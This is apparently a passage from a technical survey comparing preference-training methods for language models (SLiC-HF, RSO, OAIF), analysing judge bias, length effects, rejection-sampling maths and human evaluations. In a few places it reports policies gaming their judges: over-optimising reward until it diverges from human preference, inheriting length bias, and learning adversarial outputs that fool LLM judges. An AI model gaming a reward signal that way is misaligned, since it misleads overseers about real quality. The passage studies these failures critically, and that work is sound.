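The pairwise judge computed every win rate in this table, including that of the policy trained on its own judgments. It would score any quirk the policy had learned from it as quality. That alone could explain the policy's 3.8-point lead over the one trained with the pointwise judge.

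Another weakness of the comparison is that the two policies differed in more than their judges. The pairwise judge produced seven pairs through the tournament, while the pointwise judge scored all eight summaries and Zhao and colleagues then sampled eight pairs from the list. The later test of tournament rounds showed that changing the choice of pairs can by itself move this kind of win rate by two points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pairwise judge does better because it avoids the noise of converting human comparisons into individual scores. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it.

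The advantage also does not hold everywhere. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a pointwise grader chose better proofs than either a knockout tournament or a comparison of all pairs. The paper's explanation is that a strong scoring function with plenty of context matters more than the format of the comparison.

The gap between further fine-tuning and SLiC-HF is much larger. Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples, which is close to what ILF does after its judge has chosen a rewrite, reached 65.43 percent. Training on both winners and losers from the same kind of samples reached 86.21 percent. Even allowing for a biased measure and summaries that were ten words longer, the 21-point gap suggests that the rejected responses carried useful information.

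### Human evaluations and the effect of length

Zhao and colleagues confirmed the larger gap with human raters. Three raters judged each of 100 posts, choosing among four summaries. The raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73 percent of the time, the human reference 13 percent, and the SFT model and the further fine-tuned model 5 percent each, with ties making up the rest. On a five-point scale, SLiC-HF averaged 3.82, and the further fine-tuned model came second with 3.32. The raters also marked slightly more of the SLiC-HF summaries as factually correct, 96.6 percent against 94 to 95 percent for the others, though a difference that small means little with 100 posts.

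Zhao and colleagues next compared their method with RLHF, using published summaries from a 6-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF at the time. The two methods started from SFT models of about equal quality. Raters preferred the T5 SFT model 56 percent of the time, but the difference was not significant.

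Human raters preferred the SLiC-HF policy trained with the pairwise judge to the PPO model 66 percent of the time, a significant difference. They preferred the policy trained with the pointwise judge to the PPO model 56 percent of the time, which was not significant. Because these results come from people, they are better evidence for the pairwise judge than the automatic win rates, although the raters did not compare the two SLiC-HF policies side by side.

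The winning summaries were also longer, at 36.9 words against 33.0 for the PPO model. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the reference and compared average quality within each group. SLiC-HF still clearly beat the SFT model and further fine-tuning, but its advantage over the PPO model largely disappeared, and they describe the two as similar. SLiC-HF arguably matched PPO with a policy about one-eighth the size, though its judge was nearly twice as large as the PPO model's 6-billion-parameter reward model.

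Length is a particular concern with this dataset. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing good summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and an average of 38 words is probably close to that limit. When their labellers edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. The judge in SLiC-HF learned from the same comparisons and may well have picked up the same bias toward length. If so, it rewarded long summaries in both training and the automatic evaluation.

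### Direct training without a judge

Direct training takes the least compute of the variants because it requires no sampling and no judge for its training pairs. It seemed to perform almost as well as sample-and-rank, scoring 82.92 percent, but that result depended on a judge. Zhao and colleagues found that the summaries kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length, even as the loss fell as expected. They used the pairwise judge to choose the best checkpoint, a saved version of the policy from partway through training, and reported its score.

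The researchers suspect the problem arose because the human comparisons covered summaries from several OpenAI models, and some of that text may have been unlike anything the T5 policy would write. Sample-and-rank uses the SFT model's own text, and with that method the length did settle.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with outside judges, leaving out the regulariser and using only first-round pairs. The figures are win rates over the reference responses:

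| Task and judge | Direct training | Sample-and-rank |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, judge used in training | 86.92% | 90.15% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2-S trained on the same comparisons | 79.76% | 80.19% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2-L prompted with examples | 60.54% | 67.34% |
| Dialogue, judge used in training | 35.95% | 80.82% |
| Dialogue, PaLM 2-L prompted with examples | 15.69% | 30.66% |

The two kinds of summary were almost tied when judged by PaLM 2-S, which was trained on the same human comparisons as the training judge. They differed by nearly seven points when judged by a prompted PaLM 2-L. This is probably because judges trained on the same data share biases, so a second one is a poor check on the first. In dialogue, all the judges favoured sample-and-rank by a wide margin, so the near-tie that Zhao and colleagues reported seems specific to their summarisation task and choice of judge.

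### What a fixed dataset saves and what it loses

In sample-and-rank, the judge makes all its comparisons before the policy's first update, so the feedback is offline. All the responses come from one frozen model. With 117,000 training posts and eight summaries each, the SFT model generates a little over 900,000 summaries and the judge makes about 820,000 comparisons. The SFT model can generate all the summaries in parallel, and it can process each post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries.

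PPO needs a similar number of samples, about a million in the work of Stiennon and colleagues, but it generates them in batches of 512 and has to finish updating the policy after each batch before starting the next. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter model this way took roughly 320 GPU-days.

PPO also needs more memory because it uses the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and a value model that estimates the final reward from an unfinished response. SLiC-HF keeps only the policy in memory during training, so if all four models are the same size, it needs a quarter as much memory for weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the saved memory for a larger policy. This comparison covers only weights during policy training, not the resources needed to train an 11-billion-parameter judge and run it on every pair beforehand.

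The drawback is that the judge ranks only the SFT model's samples, and the policy soon writes differently. The SFT model's summaries averaged 24 words and the trained policy's 38. Random sampling will have produced some longer summaries among the eight, but few of those the judge ranked were typical of the finished policy. If the policy develops a new fault during training, the dataset contains no example of it. Liu, Qin and colleagues name this shift as a limitation of their own fixed dataset and propose sampling from the policy during training. Guo and colleagues later tried SLiC's loss with samples drawn that way.

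However, a fixed dataset offers some protection against over-optimization. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy too hard for reward, people liked its summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. A policy trained on fixed pairs can't be rewarded for new text that the judge overrates, because the judge never scores new text. It can still learn the judge's mistakes on the original samples, and the growth in length may be an example.

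Drawing 64 summaries per post from the SFT model instead of eight raised the win rate only from 86.21 to 86.41 percent, according to the training judge, and increased the average length to 40.5 words. Using a larger policy helped far more. With 11 billion parameters and eight samples per post, the policy reached 96.10 percent, though this figure also comes from the judge that ranked its training data.

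## Sampling from an estimated best policy: RSO, September 2023

The SLiC-HF policy trains only on summaries from the SFT model, although its own summaries are quite different by the end of training. Four months later the same team at Google, with one new member, proposed RSO, which trains on responses closer to what the finished policy would write. That policy doesn't exist yet when the data are collected, so RSO estimates it. The SFT model writes 64 responses to each prompt, a separate judge scores them, and RSO randomly keeps eight, favouring those with high scores. The judge then compares the eight in pairs, and the policy trains on the results.

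### The best policy under a KL penalty

"Best" here means best at RLHF's penalised objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so we can merge the two terms:

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\big(\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)\Big]$$

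The product inside the second logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all possible responses. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

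If the SFT model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, then $\pi^*$ makes the one with the higher reward $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the other. This ratio is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.6 at $\beta = 2$.

### Why the source of the pairs might matter

DPO inverts this formula to write the probability of each verdict in terms of $\pi^*$, then fits a policy to the observed verdicts. Liu, Zhao and colleagues treat this as estimating the distribution $\pi^*$ by maximum likelihood, and argue that the pairs should therefore come from $\pi^*$. Neither the DPO experiments nor SLiC-HF used such pairs.

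The argument is overstated as a matter of statistics. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the formula for the verdict holds for any two responses, wherever they came from. Maximum likelihood can recover the right answer from pairs of almost any origin if the Bradley-Terry model is true, the policy is flexible enough, and the pairs are plentiful and varied. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, in theory, the ideal solution under Bradley-Terry can be the same for every sampling distribution.

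The better case for RSO is that practice falls short of those conditions. When the number of pairs is limited, a policy trained mostly on mediocre responses learns little about telling good ones from very good ones, which it will need to do once it has improved. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports this with an analysis of DPO's gradient, in which frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal.

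Preferences may also fail to fit Bradley-Terry. Chen, He and colleagues study this case through Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose solution has a simple form. Under IPO, a response's reward is its average probability of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution, so changing that distribution changes the reward. They prove that no fixed sampling distribution always ranks the best response first, even when that response beats every other one head to head. A distribution chosen to suit the preferences can. The distributions in their proof give more weight to preferred responses, which is roughly what RSO does.

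### A reward from comparisons with a baseline

To sample from $\pi^*$ one needs a reward, but a pairwise judge only compares. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of judge as SLiC-HF and have it compare each response $y$ with a fixed baseline response $y_b$ to the same prompt. If $p$ is the choice-token probability of $y$, the reward is its log-odds, also called the logit:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

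Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y_b))$, where the baseline $y_b$ is a random sample from the SFT model. Setting the baseline's reward to zero and inverting the sigmoid gives the formula.

Under Bradley-Terry, it does not matter which random response serves as the baseline, because a different baseline adds the same constant to every reward for that prompt. The factor $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant in $\pi^*$, and the sampler uses only differences between rewards. A position bias that is constant in log-odds also cancels, because every candidate occupies the same slot in the prompt.

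The baseline stops cancelling when the judge's verdicts are intransitive. Suppose the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each with probability 0.7. The rewards then depend entirely on which response serves as the baseline:

| Baseline | Reward of $y_1$ | Reward of $y_2$ | Reward of $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| $y_2$ | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |
| $y_3$ | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

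In a full cycle, each choice of baseline gives a different response the highest reward. This is an extreme case, but any departure from Bradley-Terry makes the gaps between rewards depend somewhat on the baseline. Liu and colleagues mention the option of comparing every pair of responses and solving for the most consistent set of rewards, but leave it for future study. With 64 candidates, this would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

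A very weak baseline makes the reward too sensitive to small errors in the judge's probability. When Lee, Kim and colleagues used an empty response as the baseline in their own experiments, the judge's probability was always close to 1, where the logit magnifies small differences. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become rewards of 4.60 and 6.91, a larger gap than the one between the rewards for 0.5 and 0.9, and few judges are reliable to the third decimal place. An SFT sample is a better baseline because it should win a fair share of its comparisons.

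Lee, Kim and colleagues also found that a judge's raw choice probabilities make poor rewards in reinforcement learning. This matters less for RSO, which uses the scores only to decide which responses to keep. If an overconfident judge's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be, doubling $\beta$ gives exactly the same selection as correct log-odds would.

### Keeping eight of 64 candidates

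Rejection sampling is a standard statistical technique for drawing from one distribution when it is only practical to draw from another. One draws $y$ from $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $M$ is the smallest number that keeps this fraction from exceeding 1. The accepted draws follow $\pi^*$. Here the ratio of the two distributions is $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, and $M$ is its largest value, $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$. The factor $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, drops out:

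$$\text{acceptance probability} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

In practice, $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates still available. For each prompt the procedure runs as follows:

1. The SFT model writes 64 candidates.
2. The judge compares each candidate with the baseline, which gives it a reward.
3. The sampler goes through the candidates, draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each, and accepts the candidate if the number is below its acceptance probability.
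4. If it has fewer than eight after a full pass, it sets the accepted ones aside, recomputes $r_{\max}$ and goes through the rest again.
5. The judge compares the eight in four pairs, and the policy trains on the four verdicts.

Take three candidates that beat the baseline with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. On the first pass their chances of acceptance are:

| Probability against the baseline | Reward | Acceptance at $\beta = 0.5$ | Acceptance at $\beta = 2$ |
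|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.067 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.33 |

These numbers are easy to check because the reward is a log-odds, so the acceptance probability is the ratio of a candidate's odds to the best candidate's odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The weakest candidate has odds of 1 and the best has odds of 9, so the weakest is accepted with probability $(1/9)^2 \approx 0.012$ when $\beta = 0.5$ and $(1/9)^{1/2} \approx 0.33$ when $\beta = 2$.

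The sampler always accepts the best remaining candidate, so every pass accepts at least one. Removing that candidate raises the others' chances of acceptance. If the sampler accepts only the 0.9 candidate on the first pass at $\beta = 0.5$, it is certain to accept the 0.7 candidate on the next, and the chance for the 0.5 candidate rises from 0.012 to 0.18.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the acceptance probability of every candidate except the current best. Each pass then accepts only the top candidate, so the sampler keeps the eight highest-scoring responses. If it kept one response instead of eight, this would be best-of-N selection. With a very large $\beta$, the sampler accepts everything, and the eight are ordinary SFT samples. Liu and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as a measure of trust in the judge, which should be smaller when the judge is more accurate and robust.

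The name "rejection sampling" causes some confusion because papers on language models, including those on Llama 2 and Anthropic's early assistants, use it for best-of-N or top-k selection, which has no random acceptance step. Lambert also uses it this way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, and cites RSO as a more principled treatment.

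RSO's samples follow $\pi^*$ only approximately. The proof that they follow it exactly assumes an unlimited supply of candidates, and 64 is not many when good responses are rare. If the SFT model would write a particular excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, the chance that it appears among 64 candidates is about 6 percent, and if it doesn't appear, no setting of $\beta$ can select it. Liu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the candidates came from a narrower distribution than the SFT model's own.

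### DPO and SLiC as two classifiers

Liu and colleagues also showed that the losses of DPO and SLiC are two standard ways to solve one classification problem. The task is to predict which response in a pair won, and the prediction depends on a single number:

$$z = \gamma\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]$$

As in the DPO loss, $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability relative to the SFT model, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. A positive $z$ means the policy orders the pair correctly. DPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$, the loss of logistic regression. SLiC's loss, once corrected to measure log-probabilities relative to the SFT model, is $\max(0, 1 - z)$, the hinge loss of a support vector machine.

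| $z$ | Logistic loss (DPO) | Hinge loss (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0 |

Seen this way, the loss and the source of the pairs are separate choices, and any loss can go with any source.

In DPO's derivation $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same quantity, but Liu and colleagues tuned them separately and settled on $\beta = 0.5$ for the sampler and $\gamma = 0.05$ for the loss. These settings fit poorly with their own argument. With unlimited data, a loss with $\gamma = 0.05$ fits a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{r/0.05}$, while the pairs come from one proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{r/0.5}$. For the candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 above, the sampled distribution favours the better one by an extra factor of 15, while the fitted policy would favour it by a factor of about 500 billion. Training stops long before that point,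 but the pairs in the experiments still did not come from the policy that the loss was fitting. The results therefore test the looser idea that pairs of better responses make better training data.

### Nine combinations of loss and pairs

The main experiment trained a 770-million-parameter T5-large policy with each combination of three losses and three sources of pairs. The sources were the original human-labelled pairs, pairs of SFT samples labelled by the judge, and pairs from RSO's sampler labelled by the same judge. The tasks were the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness. On the dialogues, the judge agreed with people on 69.75 percent of held-out pairs.

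The figures below are win rates over the reference responses according to PaLM 2-L. It judged each pair eight times, four in each order, and a response won only if the average was clear enough.

| Task and loss | Human-labelled pairs | SFT samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 67.72% | 69.02% | 71.86% |
| Summaries, original SLiC | 60.54% | 67.34% | 69.26% |
| Summaries, corrected SLiC | 66.63% | 68.46% | 70.84% |
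| Dialogue, DPO | 24.01% | 39.56% | 40.98% |
| Dialogue, original SLiC | 15.69% | 30.66% | 32.56% |
| Dialogue, corrected SLiC | 22.89% | 35.96% | 38.58% |

RSO's samples gave the best result with every loss on both tasks, but the gain over SFT samples was only 1.4 to 2.8 points. In dialogue, switching from human-labelled pairs to the SFT model's own samples added 13 to 16 points, so most of the benefit there came from training on the model's own text with a judge's labels, which SLiC-HF already did.

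Two simpler methods that don't use the losing responses did worse on summaries. RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the single best sample, reached 53.77 percent. ReST, which fine-tunes on all samples above a score threshold, reached 34.36 percent.

One could object that RSO had 64 candidates to choose from and the SFT runs only eight. A further experiment on summaries with the DPO loss deals with part of this objection:

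| Source of pairs | Pairs per post | Win rate, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Eight SFT samples, first round only | 4 | 68.51% |
| 64 SFT samples, first round only | 32 | 68.84% |
| 64 SFT samples, full tournament | 63 | 71.08% |
| RSO, first round only | 4 | 71.86% |
| RSO, full tournament | 7 | 71.69% |

Training on four RSO pairs per post beat training on 32 random pairs by three points, so the selection matters more than the number of pairs. The closest rival was the older full tournament over all 64 samples, which, like RSO, gives extra weight to high-scoring responses. The tournament needs 63 comparisons per post, while RSO needs 67, of which 63 score the candidates and four label the pairs. RSO was only 0.8 points ahead, though its policy learned from far fewer pairs. Liu and colleagues put sampling and ranking at less than 10 percent of total training time.

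On the summaries, they also tried $\beta$ at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for the sampler, and 0.5 did best. For the loss, they tried $\gamma$ at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.05 did best. They take the weaker result at $\beta = 0$ as support for their warning that top-k selection relies too heavily on the judge. That explanation is doubtful, because the win rates in the $\beta$ test came from the training judge, and a policy that had learned to exploit this judge should have scored well with it. The eight highest-scoring responses may instead be so similar in quality that the verdicts between them are mostly noise.

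The judge scored the candidates, labelled the pairs and picked the best checkpoint of the policy, so a systematic error in the judge could compound across these stages.

### Human raters, a larger policy and a new task

Human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three responses side by side, one from each source of pairs. They rated each response from 1 to 5 and chose the best. Three people judged each item, and the majority decided.

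| Task and loss | Human-labelled pairs | SFT samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| Summaries, corrected SLiC | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogue, DPO | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogue, corrected SLiC | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

(The percentages are how often raters chose the response as best, with the average rating in brackets. Ties make up the rest.)

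This is the strongest evidence for RSO, because the raters' choices don't depend on the judge's habits, and the margin on summaries is much wider than in PaLM 2-L's win rates. The runner-up on summaries also differed. The raters chose the policy trained on human-labelled pairs about twice as often as the one trained on SFT samples, while PaLM 2-L's win rates were slightly higher for the latter. If the raters were right, training on SFT samples gave worse summaries than training on human-labelled pairs, and sampling from the SFT model was worthwhile only with RSO's selection of better samples.

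With the DPO loss and an 11-billion-parameter policy, as large as the judge, the results depended on the task. On summaries, PaLM 2-L scored the three sources at 85.03, 85.66 and 86.01 percent, so RSO had almost no advantage. The training judge already scored the RSO policy at 98.29 percent, so further training on its judgments may have had little to add. On dialogue, the figures were 52.80, 66.79 and 70.26 percent, and RSO's lead over SFT samples was 3.5 points, up from 1.4 with the small policy. The improvements over DPO that Liu and colleagues report, 1.1 and 33.1 percent, are relative and include the effect of switching to the model's own samples.

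The RSO paper also tests whether the method works on a new kind of text. The Reddit summariser generated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the Reddit judge compared them, and the policy was trained on the judge's verdicts without any reference summaries of news. RSO sampling beat SFT sampling by 1.1 to 2.3 points, so the judge's rankings were still somewhat useful outside its training domain.

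### Three labels for one method

Liu and colleagues call RSO offline because all the sampling and judging happens before the policy's first update. Lee, Kim and colleagues use a compatible label, off-policy, because the responses come from the initial model, and the policy has changed by the time it learns from them.

RSO is off-policy with offline feedback under the definitions in Guo and colleagues' appendix, which count samples from the initial model as off-policy once training has changed the policy, and verdicts collected before training as offline. Guo and colleagues nevertheless list RSO as on-policy with online feedback, apparently because a trained model supplies fresh verdicts and steers the samples towards the optimal policy.

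Liu and colleagues describe RSO's data as closer to on-policy RLHF because the data are meant to match the policy at the end of training, whereas ordinary offline data match it best at the start. This reasoning has some merit, but the match depends on a prediction of the final policy. Where that prediction is wrong, RSO has the same weakness as any other fixed dataset.

### Later tests of rejection sampling for pairs

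The most direct outside test found almost no benefit. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) added components of various DPO successors to plain DPO one at a time, starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct. They modified RSO by replacing each reward with its percentile among the responses to the same prompt, because the spread of rewards varied between prompts, and by pairing the best accepted response with the worst. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They used two judges, each with and without a correction for length.

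Averaged over the four measures, rejection sampling improved DPO by 0.09 points. Adding it to a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length lowered the average by 0.93 points. The standard errors for the uncorrected win rates were about 1.5 points, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. This comparison was a harder test of RSO than the original, because the baseline already paired the best and worst of five responses according to a reward model, whereas Liu and colleagues compared RSO with pairs of random samples. Together, the two results suggest that some selection by reward helps and that its exact statistical form matters less.

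Pairing RSO's eight responses at random also often produces pairs that are hard to judge, because all eight tend to score well and so are close in quality. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses how fast DPO converges and finds that the ideal sampler instead favours pairs with a wide reward gap, drawing a pair with a gap of 2 about 2.4 times as often as a pair with no gap. The result holds for small sets of responses, where finding good ones is not a problem. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that if the preferred responses come from the reference model, the rejected ones must come from a distribution that leans away from the target policy, whereas RSO draws both from one distribution. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares pairings empirically. It picks responses at seven set points of the reward distribution, from the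 minimum to the maximum, and trains a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings.

In *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team at PayPal applied RSO's acceptance rule to whole pairs to teach Qwen3-8B to skip its written reasoning on easy shopping requests. The rule accepts a pair with probability $\exp((\Delta - \Delta_{\max})/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the rewards of its two responses and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap for that prompt. With their $\beta$ of 0.1 and a largest gap of 1, a pair with a gap of 0.9 is accepted 37 percent of the time and a pair with a gap of 0.5 less than 1 percent. The reward was 1 for a correct tool call and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for long reasoning that was larger for easier requests, so no judge was involved.

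Even with filtered pairs, the model trained with DPO's loss alone reasoned on every request and got 63.82 percent of tool calls right. When Ge and colleagues added an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, accuracy rose to 89.24 percent, the model reasoned on only 6.1 percent of requests, and the average output shrank from 452 tokens to 88. Liu and colleagues had dropped this term from SLiC because it made no difference, and in the RainbowPO tests it did harm. Its value seems to depend on the task. Learning to stop reasoning is a much larger change in behaviour than learning to write a slightly better summary, and DPO's loss may not be enough to produce it because it depends only on the gap between two responses.

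Liu and colleagues note that RSO can also run for several rounds, each starting from the last policy. Chen, He and colleagues analyse such loops, in which each policy supplies the samples and the reference model for the next. They show that when the updates are large and most samples come from the latest policy, cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate without settling. If the preferences follow a strong, consistent order, the policy can instead collapse onto a few responses. They prove this for IPO, find similar behaviour for DPO, and identify milder settings under which the loop converges.

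## Asking another model during training: OAIF, February 2024

OAIF (online AI feedback) removes RSO's need to predict what the finished policy will write. At every training step, the current policy writes two responses, another language model picks the better one, and the policy learns from that pair. Guo and colleagues tested the method mostly with PaLM 2-XS ("extra small") as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge.

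### One training step

For a single prompt, a step runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses.
2. The judge compares them twice, once in each order, and the average of the choice-token probabilities decides the winner.
3. The policy takes one gradient step on the loss for that pair.
4. The next step draws a new prompt, and the updated policy writes the next two responses.

Guo and colleagues tried three losses, each of which depends only on the gap $g = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, where $\Delta(y)$ is again the change in a response's log-probability relative to the SFT model:

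| Loss | Formula | Setting of $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta g)$ | 0.1 |
| IPO | $\big(g - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\; 1 - \beta g)$ | 0.002 |

IPO pulls the gap towards a target, here 0.5, and penalises overshooting. With $\beta$ at 0.002, the SLiC loss reaches zero only at a gap of 500. A short summary will hardly ever produce a gap that large, so in practice the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is the same for every pair.

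The policy's weights affect a training step in three ways. They determine which responses the policy samples, they influence the verdict through those responses, and they enter the loss directly. OAIF computes the gradient only through the direct effect on the loss and treats the responses and the verdict as fixed data, which is called a stop-gradient. The update is then calculated as in ordinary DPO. RLHF can't do this because the weights affect its objective only through the sampling, so it needs policy-gradient methods and usually a value model to reduce their noise.

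OAIF requires many more judge calls than the earlier methods. Each step used 128 prompts, 256 responses and 256 calls to the judge. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs. A run of 12,000 steps, the length of their main comparison, takes about 3.1 million calls, almost four times as many as the SLiC-HF tournament over its whole dataset.

### A judge that needs only a prompt

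Unlike the judges of SLiC-HF and RSO, the OAIF judge is not trained on human comparisons from the task. For summaries, it receives a prompt that defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and it must answer "1" or "2". OAIF therefore depends on the judge's earlier training to have given it roughly the right preferences and the ability to follow such instructions.

The prompted judge agreed with people about as often as the fine-tuned judges did, though the test pairs may have differed. Higher accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore can't explain any advantage of OAIF over the methods that use them. A prompted judge may still be more accurate on unfamiliar text, since it did not learn the task from one fixed set of older responses.

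### Online and offline training compared by people

Guo and colleagues compared OAIF with offline training on human-labelled pairs. Human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5 and chose the better one:

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Average rating, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
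| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

The percentages in the first row are consistent with a test of only 91 posts, but even with so few, the margin is far too wide to be due to chance. The choice of loss also mattered less in online training. The three online summarisation policies score within 0.11 points of one another, while the offline ones differ by up to 0.53.

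Offline DPO overfitted its fixed data. Its win rate over the SFT model, as judged by Gemini Pro (another Google model), dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps. Guo and colleagues picked a good checkpoint of each policy for the human raters, so this drop doesn't explain the human results.

They also compared online DPO with offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF in a four-way test on summaries. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) trains a reward model on a language model's labels instead of human ones. Raters preferred online DPO 58 percent of the time, offline DPO 7 percent, RLHF 6 percent and RLAIF 3 percent, with ties making up the rest. The labels for RLAIF also came from PaLM 2-L, so OAIF's advantage over RLAIF did not come from a better source of preferences.

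Online DPO produced noticeably longer summaries, which the raters may have preferred. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and compared average ratings. Online DPO scored higher than the other three methods at every comparable length. This control is rough, since summaries of similar length from different policies may be about different posts, but it makes length an unlikely explanation for most of the gain.

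### Judge size and weaker judges

Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation run with smaller judges and the same PaLM 2-XS policy. Gemini Pro computed these win rates for online DPO:

| Judge | Against SFT model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.80% | 41.30% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

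All the online policies beat the SFT model, but only the one trained with the largest judge beat offline DPO. The policies with XS and S judges also trained on fresh samples and verdicts at every step, so online training did not make up for a weak judge on this task. Most of the improvement came between the S and L judges.

Human raters saw a smaller difference with the smallest judge, XS. They gave the policy trained with it an average of 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. These scores suggest that a judge of the policy's own size roughly matched human labels rather than losing to them. This is still useful because the online policy needed no human comparisons. Guo and colleagues note that the policy could judge itself, but that would limit the judge to the policy's size, and a larger judge does much better.

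They next tested whether a judge can improve a policy larger than itself. On helpfulness, they trained PaLM 2-S with verdicts from the smaller PaLM 2-XS. The trained policy beat its SFT model 77.36 percent of the time and offline DPO 59.44 percent of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the figures were 92.19 and 89.26 percent. The smaller judge improved the policy, but much less than the larger judge did.

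Guo and colleagues relate this result to research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies whether a weak model's supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities. Teacher and student usually do the same task in that research, but here the teacher's task is easier, since comparing two answers takes less skill than writing a good one. This is a plausible reason for the result, but the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment also doesn't show why the XS judge beat offline DPO here but lost to it on summaries, because both the task and the policy size changed.

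Training with a stronger judge may also lead a policy to exploit judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with a stronger reference judge, partly because they had learned to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses a language model as judge. High win rates from Gemini Pro are therefore weaker evidence for OAIF than the human ratings.

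### Changing what the judge rewards

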